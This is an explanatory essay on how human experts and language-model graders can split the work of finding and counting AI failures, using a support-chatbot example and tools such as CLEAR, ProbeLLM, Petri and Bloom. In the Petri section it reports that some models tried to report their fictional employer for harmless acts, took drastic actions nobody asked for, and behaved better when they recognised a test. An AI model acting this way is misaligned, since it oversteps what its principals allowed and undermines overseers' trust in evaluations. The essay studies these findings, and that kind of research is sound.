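# How human experts and language-model graders should divide the work of finding AI failures and counting them

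## Finding a failure and counting it are different jobs

AI evaluation is the practice of checking how well an AI system does what its makers and users want. Much of this work consists of two jobs, finding the ways a system fails and measuring how often each failure happens. People used to do both by reading the system's output. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read and judge that output far faster and more cheaply, and developers have given them a growing share of the work. Researchers and practitioners disagree about how much of it people should still do.

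### A chatbot with 10,000 conversations a week

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and arranges refunds in 10,000 conversations a week. For each conversation, the shop stores a full record called a trace, or a transcript in some sources. It includes the messages on both sides and the chatbot's tool calls, which are the requests it sends to other software such as the order database. The tool calls matter because a reply can look fine on its own. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

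An employee who reads some of the traces notices that the chatbot sometimes promises a refund that the shop's policy rules out. Once the employee has seen this several times and has named and defined it, the shop has a failure mode, a recurring way the system goes wrong. The employee then writes a rubric, the criteria for deciding whether a trace shows the failure. The rubric might require that the chatbot promised the refund, rather than just offering to ask a colleague, and that the order was outside the 30-day return window.

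The shop can now give a language model the rubric and a trace and prompt it for a yes or a no. A model used this way is a grader, though most research papers call it an LLM (large language model) judge.

### Searching without a list, counting with one

When the employee began to read, no list of failure modes existed, so nobody could have said what to look for, how many kinds of failure there were, or when the search would be complete. The usual method is error analysis, which means reading traces, noting whatever went wrong, and sorting the notes into a taxonomy, a list of failure modes with their definitions. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation to engineers, advise in *AI Evals* that a reader should continue until new traces stop revealing failure modes or changing the existing ones, and should expect to review at least 100 traces. This is a sensible stopping rule, but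 it cannot prove that no failure modes remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers hunt for a system's weaknesses. Red-teaming can reveal failures that nobody expected, but finding none does not show that the risk is low.

Measuring prevalence, the share of traces that show a given failure mode, is more regular work because it means asking the same yes-or-no question about many traces. It requires a definition that different readers would apply the same way and a specified population, since the same failures give different rates over different populations. If 500 of the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations contain a wrongful refund promise, the prevalence is 5%. If only 2,000 of the conversations concern refunds, the prevalence among those is 25%. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives one without naming its population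 is of little use.

The two jobs also need different samples. A good way to find new failures is to read conversations that ended in a complaint, ran unusually long or triggered repeated retries. A failure that appears in 30 of 100 such conversations may still be rare among all the week's conversations, so estimating its prevalence requires a random sample of them. Husain and Shankar recommend artificial test conversations for starting error analysis before a product has enough users, but warn that these cannot show how common a failure is in real use either.

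Counting a failure also takes more conversations than finding it. If a failure occurs in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly contain at least one example, and one clear example can be enough to put the failure on the list. But if the sample contains exactly five, the 95% confidence interval for the rate still runs from about 2% to 11%. Narrowing that interval requires a larger sample, which takes people longer to read. Anthropic says that manual transcript review builds intuition for failure modes but does not scale and typically yields no clear numbers.

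Software that gives both jobs to a model still has to keep them separate. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name. In the tool's "general" mode, a language model criticises each response, groups the criticisms into recurring issues and reports how often each issue occurs. In its "static" mode, the user supplies the list of issues, and the model only matches responses to it.

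### Four measures from one table

Whether a grader can count wrongful refund promises depends on how its answers compare with those of an expert who knows the policy. Suppose the expert has labelled all 10,000 conversations. In practice, the expert would label a calibration set of a few hundred, and the shop would use it to estimate the grader's error rates.

| | Expert: failure | Expert: sound | Total |
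|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader flags** | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| **Grader passes** | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the grader flags: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of sound traces that the grader passes: 9,025 of 9,500, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged traces that are real failures: 400 of 875, or 46%.
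- Raw agreement, or accuracy, is the share of all traces on which grader and expert give the same label: 9,425 of 10,000, or 94%.

Sensitivity is calculated only from failed traces and specificity only from sound ones, so a change in the mix of the two does not by itself alter either measure. Precision depends on the mix because it is calculated from all the traces the grader flags, both failed and sound. If the failure occurred in 1% of conversations instead of 5%, the same grader's precision would drop from 46% to 14%. Some papers treat a sound output as the "positive" case, which swaps sensitivity and specificity, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

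### Why high agreement can mean little

A grader that passes every trace without reading it would agree with the expert on all 9,500 sound traces. Its raw agreement would be 95%, a little better than the working grader's 94%, but its sensitivity would be zero. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a statistical guide for medical researchers, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain that total agreement is a weighted average of agreement on positive cases and agreement on negative cases, so the negatives dominate it when positives are rare.

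In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged whether one another's feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. As graders, most of the models passed over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall agreement with the experts hid this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader with exactly those two rates would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, while one that passed everything would agree on 92.5%. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but high overall agreement can still hide a grader's failure to catch invalid feedback when such feedback is rare.

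Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree after discounting the matches they would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and the working grader has a kappa of 0.55. Kappa can therefore make a grader look less impressive than raw agreement does. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which experts judged pairs of chatbot answers. Raw agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement on an evenly split choice between two answers would give a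 kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest may come from pairs that the experts called a tie, which the raw figure excludes and kappa apparently includes.

Kappa has its own weakness because it changes with prevalence. At a failure rate of 1%, the working grader's kappa would fall from 0.55 to 0.22 even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa from its validation results for this reason, since one label heavily outnumbers the other in its test sets. A single agreement figure, whether or not it is corrected for chance, is a poor substitute for reporting both sensitivity and specificity.

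All of these measures also treat the human label as the truth, but human labels are less reliable than they look in a table. In *Catching One in Five*, a study of a food-ordering chatbot, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently mark defects in 80 conversations. The two annotators agreed on 72, or 90%, with a kappa of 0.61. One marked 15 conversations as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a genuine defect. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a re-analysis of three benchmarks that compare graders with human raters, reports that the raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of the items. A sensitivity of 80% therefore means catching 80% of what a particular person or panel would have flagged.

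### Estimating a rate, raising alerts, ranking models

The shop might want a grader to measure what share of conversations go wrong, to catch individual bad conversations so that staff can fix them, or to tell whether a new version of the chatbot is better than the old one. A grader can work well for one of these purposes but not another. The table below compares the working grader, here called strict, with a more cautious one that flags fewer conversations. The first four rows assume that 5% of conversations fail.

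| | Strict grader | Cautious grader |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, of 500 | 400 | 300 |
| False alarms, of 9,500 sound traces | 475 | 200 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 96% |
| Reported rate when 5% fail | 8.75% | 5.0% |
| Reported rate when 3% fail | 7.25% | 3.8% |

For estimating a rate, the cautious grader looks perfect at first. It reports exactly 5%, because its 200 misses and 200 false alarms cancel out. The balance is an accident of that prevalence, and once the true rate falls to 3% the grader reports 3.8%. The general relation is:

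reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Knowing the two error rates well matters most for counting failures, because an evaluator who knows them can correct a biased count.

Depression research shows the risk of skipping that step. Depression questionnaires are meant to flag people who may need a closer look, yet researchers often report the share of people above the cutoff as the prevalence of depression. *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses based on screening tools* (Levis, Yan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 69 meta-analyses. The average prevalence was 31% where the studies relied on questionnaires or rating scales, and 17% where they relied on diagnostic interviews. The studies covered different groups of people, which could explain some of the difference. But in all 12 meta-analyses that gave a questionnaire figure alongside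 one from interviews or mixed methods, the questionnaire figure was higher.

Raising alerts depends on individual verdicts, so a missed failure still affects a customer even if a false alarm offsets it in the total. The cautious grader misses 200 failures a week, each of which leaves a customer with a promise that the shop will not keep. The strict grader misses 100 but raises 475 false alarms, which would take staff about 40 hours a week at five minutes each. Which grader is preferable depends on how much harm a missed failure does. If the check can block a reply before the customer sees it, a false alarm does more harm than wasting staff time, and Husain and Shankar advise keeping false alarms very low in such checks.

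In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) evaluate graders for filtering by how often they make the same allow-or-suppress decision as people. For estimating prevalence, they use the difference between the grader's rate and the human rate. They tested five commercial models as graders of toxic comments. The usual practice of choosing a grader by its agreement with a single "correct" human label selected one that performed 34% worse than the grader selected by their own method.

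A grader can rank two versions of the chatbot correctly without getting either one's failure rate right. If the old version fails in 5% of conversations and the new one in 3%, the strict grader reports 8.75% and 7.25%. Both figures are far too high, but the order is right. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader multiplies the true difference between two models' failure rates by a constant, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. A true gap of 2 percentage points therefore appears as 1.5 points with the strict grader (J = 0.75) and about 1.2 points with the cautious one (J = 0.58).

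Collot and colleagues recommend choosing graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which orders graders exactly as J does. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, the grader with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models, against 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. True failure rates in the simulations ranged from 1% to 50%. At low rates, balanced accuracy's advantage can disappear because false alarms add random noise to the comparison. With the shop's numbers, the two graders would put the versions in the right order about equally often.

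Treating the factor as constant also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both versions. If the strict grader's specificity were 97% on the old chatbot and 95% on the new one, it would report 6.85% for the old and 7.25% for the new, so the better version would look worse.

### Three views on who should do what

Husain and Shankar hold that a person who knows the product should find the failures and set the standard, and that model graders can do the counting once someone has tested them against that person's labels. Yehudai and colleagues work from the view that language models can name the failures as well as count them. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) takes the same view and presents a method in which a model writes a structured report of a system's main types of error. Zhang and colleagues want people to keep reading whole conversations at every stage, including those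 the grader has passed, and would trust automated grading only to catch known problems when they return.

People disagree about which grading tasks language models do reliably, and whether it takes an expert to recognise failures of tone or professional judgement. They also disagree about how many human labels are needed to validate and correct a grader's count, and how long those labels stay valid when failures are rare or the chatbot and its customers change. They disagree most about what a developer stops noticing once nobody reads the traces.

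## The case for people finding failures and graders counting them

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar tell engineers to read their product's traces before automating any evaluation. They argue that a team cannot know beforehand how its product will fail, or even exactly what it will consider a failure, and that it learns both by reading traces. In *AI Evals*, they report having spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, and they expect understanding failures to take more of a team's effort than building automated checks.

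### From raw conversations to a tested grader

Husain and Shankar describe their procedure in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025, revised September 2026). The procedure starts with a pool of roughly 100 traces that covers different kinds of users and tasks. The online shop's pool would include short and long conversations about refunds, deliveries and order lookups.

The next step is open coding, a method from qualitative research. A person reads the traces and writes a free-form note about anything that seems wrong from the customer's side, without a preset list of categories. One note might say that the chatbot told a customer the parcel had shipped but gave no tracking link. Husain and Shankar want that note even if the chatbot can't fetch a link, because the customer has a problem either way and an engineer or designer may be able to fix it. Leaving causes for later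 helps the person write better notes and read more traces.

When several things go wrong in one trace, beginners should note only the first, since early mistakes often cause later ones. If the chatbot opens the wrong order, the delivery date it gives will probably be wrong too. Noting only the first failure saves time but undercounts failures that tend to come late in a conversation. Husain and Shankar accept tagging every independent failure where feasible.

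They usually recommend having one person read the traces, someone who knows the subject and the users, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". Having one judge helps a small company avoid long arguments over labels, but the resulting list of failures will reflect that person's blind spots. Larger organisations may need several readers, who should label the same traces independently before discussing them.

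The reader then sorts the notes into groups, each of which becomes a failure mode, and counts the notes in each group. This is called axial coding. At Nurture Boss, a company with an apartment-leasing assistant, this kind of review turned up problems with conversation flow, handoffs to human staff and rescheduling. According to hamel.dev's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, the team found so many problems that it needed several weeks just to fix them.

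People keep reading traces until new ones add nothing to the list, a point that qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier, looser version of this rule from a footnote by Husain, who suggests reading logs until "you feel like you aren't learning anything new".

Only some failure modes then need a grader. Many disappear once the team adds a missing instruction to the product's prompt, for example that replies should be short. Ordinary code can catch others, such as a tool call with the wrong arguments. Husain and Shankar reserve model graders for failures that persist and take judgement to recognise, because each grader needs labelled examples and regular maintenance. The wrongful refund promise is a good candidate, since the grader has to judge from the wording whether a reply promises a refund or offers to ask a colleague.

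They also want a separate grader for each failure mode. A grader that looks for many kinds of error at once is harder to align with the expert's labels, and the team learns less from its verdict about what to fix.

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100 to 200 expert labels per failure mode, split three ways. With 200 labels, the shop might use 30 as examples in the grader's prompt, 85 to improve the prompt, and the last 85 for a single final test of sensitivity and specificity. The final set has to stay unused until then because each time the team adjusts the prompt after looking at results, the grader fits those examples a little better, and its score on them becomes a worse guide to how it will do on new conversations.

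### What they would hand to a model

Models can help with most of these steps. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), on Husain's website hamel.dev, divides the work roughly as follows, with a person reviewing whatever the model produces.

| A model can help to | A person should |
|---|---|
| Propose groups for the notes, once someone has written notes on 30 to 50 traces | Read the first traces and write the notes |
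| Suggest which known failure modes apply to a new trace | Check and correct the proposed groups |
| Suggest changes to the product's prompt | Check every label that will be used to test a grader |
| Look for patterns in the labelled data | Work out why a failure happens |

Two of the page's examples concern groups that are too broad. In the first, users keep complaining about "lag" and a model files this under "performance issues", so the team never sees that slow replies are a recurring problem and does not prioritise a fix. In the second, a model groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as "login issues", although crashes are a stability problem and need a different fix from slow logins.

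Both examples are hypothetical, and a current model might well keep the crashes and the slow logins apart. But how broad a category should be still depends on what the team will do with it. If one engineer handles all login problems, a single group may be good enough, whereas a company with separate teams for crashes and speed needs two. A model can choose the right categories only if it has information about how the company works and what its priorities are, and people often don't think to explain this until they see a grouping that looks wrong.

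The example for root causes is weaker. The page says that only human review will catch patterns such as a bug that appears when users paste data from Excel. Yet it also says that models can detect that reports of lag triple at peak hours, which is much the same kind of pattern.

### Criteria drift

The advice to read first is based on a study Shankar led, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Nine practitioners, all with experience building products on language models, built automatic checks for a small task. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had gone through 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each, and described each one in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of pass-or-fail checks, thinking aloud as they worked.

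They used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggested criteria that the participant could edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then wrote several versions of a check for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a grader. Meanwhile the participant marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the version of each check that best matched those marks.

Marking outputs changed what the participants wanted to check. They came across kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of and wanted new criteria for them. They also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with a name that wasn't one. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

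Nobody had noticed that a rule against hashtags was ambiguous. One participant did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and so suited only the second participant.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and five of the nine participants showed both forms of it. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading is also how they work out what their criteria are. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before a person has judged some outputs. One participant who had started from criteria said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

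A rubric the shop wrote on the first day would therefore leave out whatever the expert was going to learn from the conversations. *AI Evals* describes a support agent that hands refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might have to read a few conversations before realising that the process frustrates customers. A grader with a rubric based on the policy would pass all of those conversations. Any method in which a model writes the error report by itself has the same problem, because the standard the model is supposed to apply may not exist yet.

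The study is small, and its participants mostly judged a task the researchers gave them. People who have worked on a product for years may start with firmer criteria. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched the criteria they wanted, so even in 2024 a model could write a useful first draft of the criteria. The study also shows that standards change, but not that they improve. A reader who relaxes "all proper nouns" to "most" may have learned what matters, or may have got used to the model's mistakes.

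A second experiment in the paper gives mixed support for letting people choose the criteria. The researchers chose the criteria for EvalGen themselves and compared its checks with those of SPADE, a fully automatic system. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, with equal rates of false alarms. On summaries of medical calls, both caught 33%, but EvalGen used fewer checks.

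Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria never fully settle, even with more reading time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, much as teachers revise a marking scheme when they see which mistakes students make. A new model or prompt changes the outputs, so people may need to revise the criteria again.

Drift also affects the labels a team uses to test its graders, since labels made before a revision follow the old standard. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Husain and Shankar tell annotators to relabel the affected examples whenever they change the rubric.

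### What 100 traces can reveal

Reading is slow, and that limits which failures a person will ever see. Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of all traces and someone reads *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that one trace does not contain the failure is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces | 3,000 traces |
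|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a person has to read about 3/p traces, where p is the fraction of traces that contain it. That is 300 traces for a 1% failure and 3,000 for a 0.1% failure. At five minutes each, 100 traces take a little over eight hours to read and 3,000 take 250 hours.

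These figures hold only if the reader recognises the failure whenever it appears. If a failure occurs in 1% of traces, a reader who notices it only half the time has a 39% chance of finding it in 100 traces, instead of 63%. The disagreements between the two annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study showed that such misses are realistic.

Saturation does not solve the problem either, because it is reasonable evidence that the list includes the common failures but weak evidence about the rest. If the shop's chatbot had 50 rare failure modes, each in 0.1% of conversations, about 5% of conversations would contain one of them. A random sample of 100 would reveal, on average, only about five of the 50. Even if the reader had found none of them so far, there would be a 36% chance that the next 20 conversations contained nothing new. A reader who stopped after 20 such conversations could easily miss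 nearly all of the rare failures.

One objection is that some rare failures are among the worst. If the chatbot reveals another customer's address in one conversation out of 1,000, that happens ten times in a week of 10,000 conversations. Someone who reads 100 of them at random has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a model could read them all.

### Letting a model choose what the person reads

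Husain and Shankar address this problem in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025). They recommend looking for rare failures through signals that tend to accompany them, such as a particular sequence of tool calls or a known kind of request, instead of picking traces blindly. Suppose all ten address leaks occur among the 500 conversations a week in which the chatbot opened two customers' orders. A reader who picked 100 of those 500 at random would have an almost 90% chance of finding at least one leak.

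This works only when someone has an idea of where to look. Husain and Shankar acknowledge that a model trained or prompted to flag likely failures favours the problems it can already detect, and that negative feedback misses whatever users don't report. They therefore keep some random traces in every batch, so the arithmetic above applies again to failures that leave no known signal.

Repeating the review helps, and they suggest reading at least 100 fresh traces each time, typically every two to four weeks. If the shop read 100 random conversations every four weeks, it would read 1,300 in a year and have a 73% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. By the end of that year, the failure could have affected about 500 customers.

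Their newest answer is the Error Discovery tool, which Husain (2026) presented on June 24 in *Automating Error Analysis*. It is a set of written instructions for a coding agent, a language model that can write and run software. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) includes it alongside similar instructions for writing a grader's prompt and testing the grader against human labels.

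The agent first studies the data and builds an app for reading and annotating it. It then clusters the traces by their features and selects a varied sample, according to skills.sh's *error-discovery* (2026), which reproduces the opening instructions. According to the same source, the tool is only for sessions in which a person takes part. The person reads the traces and writes notes. As the notes come in, the agent updates the list of failure modes, checks earlier traces for each new pattern, and looks for similar cases or different failures to show next. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, in which a system asks a person to label the examples that would be most useful to it.

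Husain and Shankar still want the reader to annotate the first 30 traces without suggestions. They warn that if the agent proposes problems too early, it can bias the reader's judgement, and the reader may miss failures that take product knowledge to spot. After that, the agent searches the remaining traces and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion.

That is much less reading than in an older version of the instructions, skills.sh's *error-analysis* (2026), which appeared on the site in March and had the user read and judge about 100 traces one by one. Thirty random traces have only a 26% chance of including a failure that occurs in 1% of traces, so the new procedure depends more on the agent's choices. Searching for traces that resemble the reader's notes will mostly turn up more examples of failures already on the list. New kinds of failure have to come from the varied sample or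 from the agent's search for something different. Husain's note gives no figures on how well this works compared with ordinary reading.

Their opinion of what models can find unaided has also shifted. In the interview *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar describes a class demonstration in which ChatGPT is shown a trace and asked whether the assistant was correct. It says yes and overlooks problems. As late as August 2026, *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps* (Yang, 2026) listed why AI is bad at "bottom-up" evals among the topics of a conversation with the pair. Such evals start from failures in real output rather than from rules set in advance.

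A month later, in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) described trying an Anthropic plugin with a colleague, Isaac Flath, on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin found problems including human handoffs, formatting and voice calls. Husain called this the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in a single pass, but he did not measure how many problems it missed.

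Husain still advised holding off, because the plugin prompted him and Flath to choose a failure to build a grader for before they had read any conversations. It recommended the rules for transferring calls, but they had no way of knowing whether that failure was real or worth the effort. Husain accepts that an agent can help find issues, but he wants people to look at the data themselves before deciding which ones deserve attention.

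## The case for letting models find failures too

A model can read all 10,000 of the shop's weekly conversations, so it may catch rare failures that a person reading 100 would probably miss. It can also test the chatbot with conversations that no customer has had yet, which may reveal a failure before it affects anyone.

### Rare failures need volume

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how much reading it takes to find rare failures. The study sorted 3,211 failed traces into a taxonomy with six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific failure modes. It then measured how much of the taxonomy appeared in random samples of different sizes.

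| Failed traces in the sample | Share of the 26 failure modes found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty traces were enough to find all 17 broader categories, so a team that only wants to know its main kinds of problem can read that many in an afternoon or two. Finding the last few failure modes took thousands of traces. These failures included sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and misreading a tool's output, both of which a developer would want to know about.

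The samples contained only failed traces, so finding the rare failures in ordinary traffic would take even more reading. If 5% of the shop's conversations fail in some way, someone would have to read about 40,000 conversations, or four weeks' worth, to collect 2,000 failures.

A person who reads traces can also find failures only in situations that have already come up. To test a new situation by hand, a researcher has to write the fake emails, documents and tools, run the model, and read the results. Anthropic argues that the range of possible behaviours is now far too large for researchers to test this way, and says its tool Petri cuts the hands-on work of testing each idea to minutes.

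### Finding failures in existing output

CLEAR, the tool from Yehudai and colleagues, works through a system's responses in four steps:

1. A grader reads each response, writes a short criticism and gives a score. It does not need a reference answer.
2. A model condenses each criticism to a summary.
3. A model reads the summaries of the imperfect responses in batches, proposes recurring issues and merges the duplicates.
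4. A model matches every criticism to the issues on the list, and the tool reports what share of responses has each issue.

A person supplies the data, picks the models and can add criteria for the task. When a system had to answer questions from documents, the added criteria helped the tool find unsupported claims that it had missed with the general prompt. With the general prompt, the tool found problems nobody had listed, such as answers that ended abruptly.

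Some of the issues are too vague to act on. For Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, CLEAR reported "omission of necessary details or steps" in 36.3% of answers to technical questions and "lack of specificity and completeness in responses" in 31.2%. An engineer would struggle to tell these two issues apart, and even more to know what to change.

Yehudai and colleagues checked CLEAR by asking 12 AI practitioners and researchers to try it. The participants rated it 4.25 on average for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness, the lowest average reported. These ratings show that they liked using CLEAR, but nobody compared the issues it found with failures that people had labelled.

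*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* does include such a comparison. Its method needs a reference answer for every task and an automatic score for every output, and it examines only outputs that scored badly. For each of these, a model takes the task, the output and the reference answer and describes the most important issue. A model then goes through the descriptions one at a time, assigning each to an existing issue type or naming and defining a new one. The result is a list of issue types with counts.

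The researchers wrote their own descriptions of 297 failed outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, school maths and question answering. The strongest models named the same issue as the researchers in about two thirds of cases, as graded by another model. In some of the mismatches, the model's description was also correct. For one output, a person had noted that the system hit its length limit and stopped too early, while GPT-4o described the answer as incomplete. A developer would need the person's description to know to raise the limit.

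Agreement on how to group the issues was much lower. The researchers measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.14 on the real data and 0.73 on artificial data made by rewording a fixed set of issues many times.

One dataset, in which systems had to rewrite toxic sentences politely, shows what a low score can look like. The model's report and the annotator's have similar headings, and both list six outputs in the wrong language. But the model counted two refusals where the annotator counted six, and 12 sentences that were still toxic where the annotator counted seven. A developer who used the model's counts to set priorities could therefore fix the problems in the wrong order, despite the similar headings.

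The reports can be useful anyway. On a set of questions about dates, the researchers revised a simple system twice using only the model's reports, and its score rose from 4% to 62%. The biggest issue in the first report was that the scoring code had marked 29 correct answers wrong because it expected only a letter, and the system gave a letter and a date. Anyone who read a few of those outputs would have noticed this, but developers often don't read them.

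A larger limitation is that this method explains failures that a score has already caught. The shop has no reference answers for its conversations, and a customer who has just been promised a refund is unlikely to leave a bad rating. When the researchers let models decide whether an output had a problem, they made up issues for correct outputs. When asked for every issue in an output, GPT-4o tended to list three, however many there were. Newer models may well do better, as Husain's trial of the Anthropic plugin suggests. The researchers advise developers to check a couple of examples of each issue.

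### Provoking failures with test questions

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProbeLLM, which writes new questions for a model and keeps searching where the model gets them wrong. It starts with questions the model has already failed, taken from an existing benchmark or supplied by the user. It can then take a "macro" step, which asks about a topic unlike those already covered, or a "micro" step, which makes a small change to an earlier question, such as swapping one name for another.

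To choose which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate *v* a score:

failure rate of the questions built on v + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

Here N(v) is the number of times the search has built on v, N(u) is the same count for the question v came from, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours questions whose variants often cause failures. The second favours questions the search has rarely built on, which keeps it from using its whole budget on the first weakness it finds.

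The model that writes the questions can run code and search the web to work out the right answer. A grader then compares the tested model's answer with that answer. Software groups the failed questions by topic and type of error, and a model describes each group. It works from typical failures and from borderline ones paired with similar questions that the tested model got right. These pairs help it avoid describing the failure too broadly.

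The failures ProbeLLM found in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell into 19 groups, while a similar number of failures from existing benchmarks fell into four. One group of GPT-5.2's failures involved hyperfine splitting in a kind of spectroscopy. Few people reading a general sample of answers would come across that topic, and fewer would notice a mistake in it.

Huang and colleagues also had people check the results. About 94% of the sampled questions had a correct reference answer, and the grader's verdicts all matched the human ones. But the remaining 6% could noticeably inflate a model's failure count. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed roughly 42% of its questions. If 6% of all its questions had a wrong reference answer and it lost the point each time, about one in seven of its apparent failures would be the tester's mistake.

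Across five tested models, 32% to 51% of the failures fitted no group. The software treats these as noise, but some may be the first examples of rare failure modes, and someone would have to read them to find out.

ProbeLLM only handles questions with a definite right answer. It could test whether the shop's chatbot gets the 30-day return rule right, but not whether the chatbot is rude to someone who missed the deadline. Its failure rates also don't measure prevalence, because the search targets questions that the model gets wrong.

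### Provoking failures in conversation

Petri tests behaviour in longer interactions. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. A researcher begins by writing a seed instruction, a paragraph that describes a situation to explore. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, three models then take part:

- The auditor invents a user, writes the target's instructions and talks to it for up to 30 turns by default. It also makes up the results of any tools the target uses, and it can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
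- The target is the model under test.
- The grader scores the trace from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score.

People then read the traces with the most worrying scores. In the first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional company they worked for, even when the supposed offence was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The researchers then varied the scenario one factor at a time and found that models reported more when their instructions gave them more freedom to act. A person reading ordinary office traces would be unlikely to think of the sugar case.

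People still do much of the searching. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that most of the time spent on seed instructions goes into thinking up behaviours and scenarios, using ideas from real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. The researchers then test a draft and read the traces to see whether the auditor did what they intended. The auditor can find something unexpected within a scenario, but people mostly decide which scenarios it explores.

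Many models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better because of it, so Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic. Several models then took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When researchers read the traces, they found that this was probably because some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more routine material. The scores alone had made the change look like an improvement.

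Anthropic warns against reading Petri's average scores as rates. The scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". If half the shop's test scenarios involved late returns, the chatbot would make wrongful refund promises far more often in testing than it does with real customers.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach, which is to search for categories of user query that lead a model to break its developer's description of how it should behave. The categories are meant to be broad enough to turn up in real use. For the shop, one might be "customers who mention a bereavement while asking for a late refund". Staff would then know which real conversations to read.

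### From a description to a rate

Bloom, also from Anthropic, starts once someone knows which behaviour to look for. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. Bloom works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads a person's description of the behaviour, plus any example traces, and explains what the test should measure and why.
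2. **Ideation.** A model writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. **Rollout.** A model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and simulating the tools.
4. **Judgment.** A grader scores each trace from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

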